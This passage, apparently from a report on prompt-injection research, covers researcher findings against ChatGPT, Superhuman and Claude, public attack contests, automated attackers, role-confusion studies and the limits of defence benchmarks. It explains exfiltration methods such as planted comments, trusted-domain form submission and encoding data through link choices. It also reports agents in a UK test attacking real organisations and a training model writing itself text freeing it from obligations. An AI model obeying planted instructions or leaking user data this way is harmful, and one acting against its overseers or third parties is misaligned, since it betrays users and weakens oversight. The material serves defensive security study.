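Tenable's other ChatGPT findings depended more on features that older websites lack. The researchers began with a common use, summarising an article, and asked who besides the author can put text on the page. Many sites let any reader comment, so the researchers set up blogs with dummy content and planted instructions in the comments. SearchGPT followed those instructions when asked for a summary.

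Tenable's researchers then tested whether the attack would work without the user naming a page. ChatGPT can search the web, so they built sites on obscure subjects, including a humorous one about their own team under the name LLM Ninjas, and waited for the search system to index them. When they asked ChatGPT an innocent question about one of these subjects, it found the site and followed the planted text. Greshake and colleagues had left this step untested in 2023. Tenable showed that it works, but only for subjects with almost no competing pages. To reach people searching for a popular subject, an attacker would also have to get a site ranked highly enough for ChatGPT to use it.

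Controlling SearchGPT was not enough to steal anything, because OpenAI had kept the user's memories away from it. But SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation, and ChatGPT reads the whole conversation before it replies to the user's next message. Tenable's researchers tested whether ChatGPT would obey instructions that appeared on its own side of the conversation, and it did. The precaution failed because OpenAI had assumed that SearchGPT's answers were safe for ChatGPT to read.

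The same weakness let SearchGPT's output change the user's saved memories, so an attack could continue in later conversations. The researchers got data out through an approved domain that forwards visitors to other sites, another old web problem. In their demonstrations, private information from a user's memories and chat history could reach an attacker's server, and in one case this could happen with every later reply.

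Tenable reported all the flaws to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some of them. Most of the research used GPT-4o, but several of the demonstrations still worked after OpenAI released GPT-5. This is consistent with the fault being mainly in how OpenAI had connected the parts, since replacing the model doesn't change the connections.

### Exceptions in existing defences

A researcher can also start from a defence that mostly works and examine its exceptions closely. PromptArmor did this with Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. The firm monitors suppliers' AI products for its customers, and it wanted to see how the risks had changed after Grammarly's recent acquisition of Superhuman.

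PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that Superhuman's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed the domain that hosts Google Docs. The same domain hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form that stores whatever people submit. Superhuman had treated the domain as a safe source of material and overlooked that it could also receive data.

In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. One unopened message contained planted text that made the assistant send the contents of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to PromptArmor's form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The researchers then checked the company's related products. Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads web pages and connects to other services, could leak data through images from any site. Grammarly's document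 editor had the same weakness, but it mattered less because the assistant there seemed to read only the open document and the user's questions.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed its first fix the next day. Further findings and patches followed before publication on 12 January 2026.

Once a researcher has thought of such a question, they can easily ask it of other products. In November 2025, PromptArmor had already found that Google's coding tool Antigravity by default allowed its browser to open a public site that records incoming requests. In January 2026, two days after the Superhuman report, Willison described the firm's similar finding about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. Cowork's list of approved destinations included Anthropic's own service, where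 an attacker can open an account. In April, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Codex could also leak a user's emails into a Google form, and OpenAI fixed the problem. The four companies don't share a list of trusted domains, but each made the mistake of trusting a domain where an attacker could collect data. That makes this a class of attack, and a researcher who knows the class can test new products for it fairly routinely.

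Paul also found an exception in a defence, but he did not know the rule when he started. He set up a web server and asked Claude to visit it, but the request failed. After 15 minutes he found that his hosting provider, Cloudflare, had added a file to the site with instructions for automated visitors to stay away. Once he had fixed that, he asked Claude to open an address that included his name, to see whether an address could carry data out, but Anthropic had blocked this.

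The refusal puzzled Paul because he had seen Claude move from page to page by itself. More testing showed that Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. The last condition helped Paul because a page's owner decides which links appear on it. If a site offers enough links, the visitor's choice among them can convey information. Anthropic had assumed that Claude could not send a message using addresses it had not written.

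Paul first got Claude to spell out his name when he asked. He then had to make it do so without the user asking. Simple planted instructions worked unreliably, and Claude treated several cover stories as suspicious before he found one that worked. In the end, his personal details reached his server during a conversation that looked normal.

The exception had been described publicly ten months earlier, in September 2025, when Anthropic released a similar web tool for developers. The documentation said the tool could visit addresses found in pages it had already opened, and warned that some risk remained. Willison discussed the rules that day and criticised other parts of them, but thought that stopping Claude from composing its own addresses safely prevented the usual kind of data theft. He also tried the consumer assistant and concluded that nobody could use its web tool to steal data. Willison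 had been writing about this problem for three years and still missed the consequence of the rule, so Anthropic's designers could easily have missed it too.

Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic paid Paul no bounty because it had already identified the problem internally. By 15 July, six days after Paul published, Claude could no longer follow the kind of links his attack used. This blocked the attack route completely but also removed a useful feature.

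### Cost and skill

The equipment for this work is cheap. Paul used the ordinary Claude assistant and one web server, and Noma's domain cost a few dollars. Some products cost more to test. In 2025 Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, and put the sum in the title of his report on his blog, Embrace The Red. He published the report during a month of daily findings on a range of tools, all of which, Willison wrote, were vulnerable to prompt injection.

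A company can easily afford $500, but that is a lot for an independent researcher who may find nothing and isn't guaranteed a reward. Prices like this probably steer independent researchers towards free and popular products. If nobody has published a flaw in an expensive product, that may be because few outsiders have tested it.

Labour is likely to be the larger expense, though the accounts of these five cases do not include the hours worked. Tenable had to build websites and wait for a search system to index them. Varonis published three Copilot findings in 2026, and the earlier ones must have made the later ones easier, because the researchers already understood the product. Contests and automated testing spread this labour over many people or machines.

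Finding these weaknesses takes a mixture of skills. UNU stresses that Varonis did not decompile code or study leaked source files. Someone who cannot program could have asked Copilot the same questions, but might not have seen why an obscure setting in a web address mattered. In the Agentforce and Superhuman cases, the researchers had to know what a content security policy does and how such policies tend to fail. Getting a model to do what the researcher wants is closer to writing than to engineering, and Paul managed it by trial and error. None of this is as demanding as finding a flaw in an operating system. Noma's discovery, for example, mainly required checking whether each domain on a list still had an owner.

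Researchers are motivated by recognition as well as money. In August 2026 the Pwnie Awards, a long-running set of prizes for security research, gave the award for best AI security research to work on AI browsers. Risky Bulletin (2026) quotes the researcher V4bel, who won in two other categories, saying that a Pwnie is probably the most motivating award. Recognition can also lead to a job for an individual or sales for a firm.

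### What researchers leave unpublished

Hardly anyone publishes a search that found nothing. Paul's dead ends are on record only because he eventually succeeded, and someone who gave up after the first blocked request would have had little reason to write about it. Readers therefore can't tell from published reports how hard a product is to attack. Ten reports about one assistant and none about another could mean that the second is safer, or that researchers spent all their time on the first. Rehberger's daily series likewise shows that many tools were vulnerable, but as a series of findings it would leave out any days when he found nothing.

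The firms' commercial interests strengthen the selection. Noma, PromptArmor, Tenable and Varonis all sell security products or services, and PromptArmor and Varonis end their reports by inviting readers to become customers. SecurityWeek noted that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform. Such firms gain most from a dramatic flaw in a famous product, which may be why so many of these findings have names like ForcedLeak and HackedGPT.

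The same interests can affect how a firm describes a flaw. Varonis illustrates the danger of CoSnitch with a board meeting and financial figures, and writes that it takes data from enterprises. But the flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, which UNU explicitly distinguishes from the enterprise version. The warning has some basis, since employees may well connect work accounts to a consumer assistant, but a reader could easily think Varonis had broken into the corporate product.

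There is less reason to doubt that the flaws existed. Salesforce, Superhuman, Anthropic and Microsoft all changed their products, and OpenAI fixed some of what Tenable reported. A vendor has no reason to disable a useful feature over an invented problem. But outsiders cannot judge how many flaws the vendors found first. Anthropic says it knew about the web-fetch gap before Paul reported it, but the public learned of it only because he wrote about it.

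## What do contests and automated testing find?

People who run contests and automated tests can count every attempt, including the failures that lone researchers seldom publish, so they can calculate success rates and compare products. But they have to decide in advance where attackers may place text and what counts as success, which limits the attacks they can discover.

### How organised searches work

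In a public contest, many people attack the same targets for prizes. The organiser writes scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a harmful action the attacker must make the agent take. Software or a language model then judges each entry.

A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, and it has since tested 100 generative AI products and models, according to Willison (2025). The team began with ordinary security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning systems. With language models, it found that simple written prompts mattered more than attacks calculated from a model's internal workings. A company decides what its red team works on and which findings to make public.

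An automated attacker is a program in which one language model writes attacks on another. Gray Swan, an AI security company, trained one called Shade partly on techniques from its public contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for which Gray Swan recorded 85 sessions of coding agents and personal agents. For each session, it picked a place where a stranger could plausibly add text and set an objective that the agent could complete in one turn. Shade wrote text for that place, and the software replayed the session on the model under test. The attack succeeded if the model carried out the objective. The report warns against comparing models too closely on this test, because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models.

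Many recent automated attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The attacker writes a group of candidate texts for one task, and the software tries each on the target and scores the result. It then subtracts the group's average score from each candidate's score and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes above-average candidates more likely and the rest less likely. If every candidate fails, all the scores are equal and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

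| Search | Who sets the target | What counts as success | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher | The researcher | Harm that the vendor can reproduce | Usually only what worked |
| Public contest | The organiser, often with vendors | An action named in advance | Every attempt, though often not in public |
| Vendor's red team | The vendor | Whatever the vendor considers harmful | Internal findings, some of them published |
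| Automated attacker | Whoever runs the test | An assigned objective | Every attempt |

### The OpenClaw email challenge

One small contest attracted attention because nobody won it. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval set up an assistant named Fiu on OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent, and posted its email address on the forum Hacker News. Anyone could email Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a file of secrets. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that about 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days. By June, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without getting Fiu to leak the secrets, according to Willison (2026).

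The model was Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable. Its only special defence was about 15 lines of instructions never to reveal the file and never to follow emailed requests to run commands, change its own files or send data out. Because Fiu was able to send email, the result is evidence about the model's own resistance. Willison took it as a sign that the labs' training against prompt injection was working.

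The challenge was in several ways easier for Fiu than a real attack might be. After a few hundred emails, the agent began dismissing messages as further injection attempts without reading them properly, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that it was probably in a security exercise. Someone attacking an ordinary user would send one message to an assistant that had no such warning. Most participants also made isolated attempts, and Irarrázaval could not afford to have Fiu answer everyone, so they had little feedback to learn from. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Messages that resembled legitimate requests came closest to succeeding. Even in a perfect test, a run of failures can only set an upper limit on the success rate.

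The challenge also tested only one way into the product, emails to Fiu, so it could not have revealed a flaw in the marketplace where OpenClaw users download add-ons called skills. Users were relying on download counts to judge which skills were safe. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that, a month before the challenge, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill there, inflated its download count by 4,000 and showed that it could run on the computers of people who installed it.

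### A contest with 464 participants

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was much larger and more controlled. The company designed it with the UK's AI Security Institute and labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, and offered $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. An earlier Gray Swan contest drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and a similar proportion succeeded.

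To win, participants usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, without its final answer giving the user any sign that something was wrong. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the site gave the models random names.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when the results are counted by scenario, because participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. However, they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker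 would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues warn that the rates do not measure how often real attacks would succeed.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model that proved easy to attack, worked on Opus 4.5. Some of this transfer may be due to the contest itself, since participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use against another. But the pattern suggests that an attack that beats a well-defended model is usually a problem for other companies too.

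The arrangements for sharing results don't fully reflect this. Each participating lab receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the British and American government institutes receive everything. A lab does not receive the attacks that beat a competitor's model, even though they may work on its own. The public gets 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any of the closed models.

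### Why fixed tests and adaptive attackers disagree

A fixed, or static, test runs a list of attacks written in advance. It takes few resources and is repeatable, but it cannot respond to the defence. An adaptive attacker sees how the agent reacts and revises the attack. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents an adaptive method based on a study of 14 models. Another paper from October 2026, *BrowseSafe++*, measures how much the choice of method matters. Its researchers gave seven agents 1,024 web tasks containing planted instructions. For each task, they tried the original text first, then let an automated attacker revise it, for up to 64 attempts in total.

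| Model | Original text succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

The fixed test gave much lower figures and ranked the models differently. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 when the attacks stayed the same, but less than half as resistant when they could change. A buyer who relied on the fixed test would have chosen the wrong model. Part of the increase must come from having 64 chances instead of one, and the figures do not separate this from the effect of revising the text. Success also varied with the attack's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time, compared with 7.90% for those that required it to change something in an application.

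Other comparisons also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but they can exaggerate the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences let through few fixed attacks but up to 50% of adaptive ones. However, because adaptive testing is expensive, the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 of those, which they already knew to be vulnerable.

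The result of an adaptive test also depends on how strong the attacker is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing tool broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own attacker broke 6 with no more than 25 queries to the target. Stronger attacking models broke the same defenders more often. An attacker can also fail completely for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026) tried an automated attacker called PISmith on several defended models, but the attacker scored zero throughout most of the runs and so had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

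### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers also use automated attackers to train agents. They collect the attacks that work and train the agent to resist them, assuming that a larger collection makes the agent safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

Both tools attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack not used in training. The most effective of the three succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 27.5% against the other copy.

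He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. Once an attacker has a trick that works, such as persuading the agent that its task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had already reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

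To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of shared techniques and scored how well that set explained a separate group of attacks. If the tools were still discovering useful techniques, the score should have kept rising as they collected more attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's score stagnated or fell. The researchers then built an attacker that earned an extra reward when a successful attack used an unfamiliar technique, and its score reached about 0.60.

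*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) correctly reports that the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups, but only one of the differences was large. In the main test, the agent trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 for the agent trained on the smaller one. The other three set-ups, which also had 40 tasks each but used a different model, a different training method or both, gave 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. These comparisons don't show that training on the larger collection was worse than no training. Repetition alone also can't explain why one collection was worse than the other, since the scores for both tools stopped improving early. The study's firmer finding is that thousands of successful attacks may contain very few ideas, so a vendor's count of them is a poor measure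 of how thoroughly it has tested a product.

### New classes or new wordings?

Contests and automated attackers mostly find new wording for known classes of attack. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. They also found five groups of successful attacks that were nearly identical apart from a few words. Attacks in the largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the five groups, a single participant had written every attack. A few of a contest's hundreds of participants may therefore produce much of the useful invention.

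A contest run by the cloud company Lambda produced similar results. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* examined 1,433 winning attacks and found that a meaningful share used the same persuasive tactic against quite different applications. Automated tests may also start from human discoveries. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents doing office work, generates its attacks from real ones that the firm's researchers had found.

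The sorting methods may hide some novelty. Dziemian and colleagues had language models reduce more than 150,000 descriptions of strategies to a short list, so an unusual attack could easily have disappeared into a familiar category. But the contest's rules matter more. All 27 strategies were forms of indirect prompt injection because the organisers had fixed where participants could insert text, so nobody could win by finding a different place to insert it.

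Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar criticism of the whole field in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, arguing that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect interactions among models, users and other software. Most of the flaws that Tenable, Noma and Paul found involved such interactions. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code did too, and it worked even though the agent had a perfect result in an earlier test.

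People working outside such tests have continued to find trust assumptions that nobody had thought to include in them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send developers' software encrypted records of a model's private reasoning, which the software later returns. In August 2026 Willison described research on these records. The companies had relied on encryption to keep the reasoning secret, but the researchers recovered it. They also found that models were much more likely to follow an instruction if it appeared in one of these records, apparently because models treat their own earlier reasoning as trustworthy. All three companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat the attacks afterwards.

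An earlier hint of this came from the arena, where the most successful strategy, by a small margin, was to imitate a model's reasoning. A contest limited to one class of attack can therefore still provide clues to another, if someone asks why a particular wording works and where else the model might encounter similar text.

The best evidence that automation can find new classes of attack by itself comes from *MUZZLE*, a 2026 paper about a tool that attacks web agents. The tool found 44 distinct attacks, and the researchers say some belong to previously unknown classes. They cite a form of phishing designed for agents and three attacks that crossed from one web application to another, which a test confined to one application could not have found. By the definition used here, the three cross-application attacks are new routes for a known class, indirect prompt injection. The phishing attack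 has a better claim to being new, although deceiving people with a false request is a very old idea.

AI systems have also contributed to discoveries in less planned ways. Varonis found one of Copilot's flaws by following a clue from Copilot itself. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training had added instructions to a summary of its own work. Agents write such summaries when they run out of space and then continue from them, so designers tend to assume that a summary contains only a record of the task. According to Willison, the added text told the model to consider itself free of obligations to companies and governments. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, and said that such additions were extremely rare and did not occur in the training run for the released model. No attacker was involved, but OpenAI had found a new source of untrusted instructions by observing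 its model, without having set out to look for one.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents with internet access on hacking exercises when some of them began attacking real people and organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and planted a prompt injection intended for other developers' coding agents. The attempts failed. Nobody had told the agent to attack an AI product, and it chose the target itself, but it used a class of attack that was more than three years old.

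## Why do defenders fail to foresee new attacks?

Vendors have known about prompt injection since 2022, and several employ red teams to look for it, yet outsiders keep finding attacks that these teams missed. Defenders miss attacks partly because models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and because a new feature can interact with all the features a product already has. They can also underestimate the risk, since most tests contain attacks that somebody already knows about and organisations tend to relax when nothing goes wrong.

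### Style counts for more than source

Developers put markers around text in a model's context to give each piece a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. If models tracked these roles reliably, they would give no authority to a command on a web page, however it was worded, and defenders would not need to predict what an attacker might write.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models do this. They first needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text internally. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers took ordinary web text, put identical copies of it inside the markers for five different roles, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden states which marker surrounded the text. Because the text never changed, this classifier,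 which they call a role probe, could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, the probe estimates

P(reasoning | *h*ₜ),

the probability that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning. It gives similar estimates for the other roles.

The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. They scored 85% again when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's text, so the false marker had almost no effect. In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four models, the researchers marked users' text as tool output. The models still represented it mostly as user text, with average probabilities between 76% and 88%. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

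Researchers also tested whether role confusion makes attacks succeed. They combined forbidden requests with text imitating a model's reasoning, then had another model rewrite the imitation to make the same argument in a different style. The rewriting reduced average attack success from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the models were probably not evaluating the arguments at all.

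That experiment tested jailbreaking, because the forbidden request came from the user. Better evidence about indirect prompt injection comes from 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file while it summarised a web page. Only the text around the planted command varied. The success rate was 2% where the model represented the command as least like user text and 70% where it represented the command as most like user text.

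Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist a command planted in a web page for two different reasons. It may detect that the command came from the page, which would also protect it against new kinds of attack. Or it may recognise a kind of attack from its training, which protects it only against similar attacks. They conclude that current models mostly do the latter, and that defenders will have to keep responding to new attacks as they appear. More training on known attacks can also make a model less useful, since one trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user's request.

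Role probes require access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use them only on four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They tested their attacks on six OpenAI models. In the jailbreaking test, forged reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the newest of these, the GPT-5 series, and more than 80% of the time against the others. Later models may track roles better still.

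Role confusion explains why nobody can list in advance every wording that will work. It is a weaker explanation for the flaws in Superhuman and in Claude's web browsing, which were gaps in barriers outside the model.

### Every new feature adds paths

An invented example shows how such gaps arise. Suppose an assistant can read five kinds of untrusted material: web pages, emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and support tickets. It has four stores of private data and three ways to send data out. Stealing data takes one of each, the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta, so the number of paths to check is

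5 × 4 × 3 = 60.

Another team then lets the assistant post messages in a chat workspace. This adds one outward channel, and the number of paths becomes

5 × 4 × 4 = 80.

One feature has added 20 paths. The team that built the feature may have tested it thoroughly without trying it with every source and store.

These numbers are illustrative, and a real product could have more paths or fewer. Text can also reach the model indirectly, as when Tenable's planted instructions passed from SearchGPT into ChatGPT's conversation. If text from every source in the example could reach the model in three ways (directly, through saved memories, or through a stored document), the original 60 paths would become 180. But many paths will not work in practice, and defenders do not have to test each one. The original assistant has only 12 parts, and reliably blocking its three outward channels closes all 60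 paths. The number of paths is a serious problem mainly for defenders who check behaviour path by path or do not know all of their channels.

Some real flaws come from combining features that are each reasonable alone. In May 2026 Willison described one in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work. Microsoft allowed the agent to email its own user without approval, which looks safe because nobody else receives the message. But opening the message could load images from outside servers, and Microsoft's file store could create links that opened a file without a login. Together, these features could give an attacker the user's files.

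The coding tool Cline had a similar problem. Its developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public, and they assumed the publishing process was safe because the agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. The researcher Adnan Khan found that the sorting and publishing jobs shared stored files, so a stranger's report could affect what Cline shipped. According to Willison, who wrote about the case in March 2026, Cline did not deal with Khan's disclosure promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version, which has since been retracted.

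Safeguards can also interact badly. Anthropic gives an example in the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. A filter against hacking passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of coding agents, the older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded against it 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had therefore made the agents more vulnerable to these attacks. Switching models did not have this effect on a separate benchmark, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

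Defenders can't blame complexity for every attack they fail to foresee. In June 2026, Willison discussed reports that people had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. Meta had connected the assistant to its account-recovery process, and it could have seen the risk without counting possible attack paths.

### A clean result covers only the attacks in the test

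Testing should catch what designers overlook. One strong published result concerns auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a detector looks for planted instructions in the material that tools return, and a separate classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models.

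Zero successes does not mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts would be (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%.

If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would turn up less than one time in 20.

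Even this bound is too low, because the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Ten runs of one scenario reveal much less than ten different attacks would. Counting each scenario as one trial reduces the number of trials from 720 to 72 and raises the bound to about 4%.

Both bounds also rest on the assumption that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had kept its scenarios from Anthropic, so the newer models had not trained on them. But it had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not tailored them to the newer ones. The 720 failures of one kind of attack put no limit on the chance that an attack relying on a different trust assumption will succeed. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode, which Willison (2026) agreed was not prompt injection, was such an attack.

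The test is also weak evidence about auto mode. With the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows more clearly how much results depend on the choice of attacks. Gray Swan ran its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. It then repeated the scenarios with a stronger version that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

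| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from about one attempt in 37 to nine in ten, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. It had previously looked safer than Fable 5.1 but now looked less safe. The conditions were harsh because both attackers had practised on the test scenarios, which a real attacker could rarely do, and Anthropic considers the result a stress test, not a forecast. Still, a defender who had seen only the earlier figures could not have predicted the later ones.

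Benchmarks become weaker tests as they age for the same reason. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that 2.0% of attacks in Gray Swan's general benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. Gray Swan had updated the benchmark by then, and Anthropic's newer figures include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. They also include answers from older models that sometimes respond in place of Opus 5, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

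A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

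Attackers can also keep trying. On Gray Swan's refreshed benchmark, Fable 5.1 yielded to a single attempt only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A formula that treats repeated attempts as independent exaggerates how much an attacker gains by persisting against one target, because some targets resist nearly everything and others fail quickly. In Gray Swan's figures for the older Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten tries and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

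As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 0.1% of those attempts succeed, the attacker gets one victim on average. A success rate that looks very low in a test can still lead to regular losses in a product with millions of users.

### When nothing goes wrong

The remaining explanation concerns organisations and comes from Rehberger's December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The title borrows a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In Willison's summary, an organisation that ignores its safety rules and gets away with it comes to treat the unsafe practice as normal. Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA came to consider the damage acceptable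 and judged the next flight by that looser standard.

Rehberger sees the same drift among companies that build agents. They know that a model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence it, but they let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so over time they reduce human checks and mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

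This argument relies on an analogy, and there is less evidence for it than Vaughan had. She could study the records of NASA's decisions, while outsiders seldom see why an AI company approved a feature. A company might also accept a risk deliberately because it considers a useful feature worth an occasional loss. But the analogy understates the danger in one respect. A worn seal fails for physical reasons, so past flights are some guide to the next one. A year with few incidents is a weaker guide to future attacks, because few people may have tried and an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something valuable.

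Individual users become less careful. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve actions one at a time, and Anthropic found that they approved 97% of requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they could say no when they read carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

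Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits Rehberger's argument. They were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

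In his essay, Rehberger criticises companies for removing human oversight, but in this experiment the human check did very little, and replacing it was an improvement. The danger now lies in relying on the replacement. In remarks that Willison quotes, Cat Wu of Anthropic said before the launch that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and a colleague joked about calling the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic is more careful in its system card, where it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

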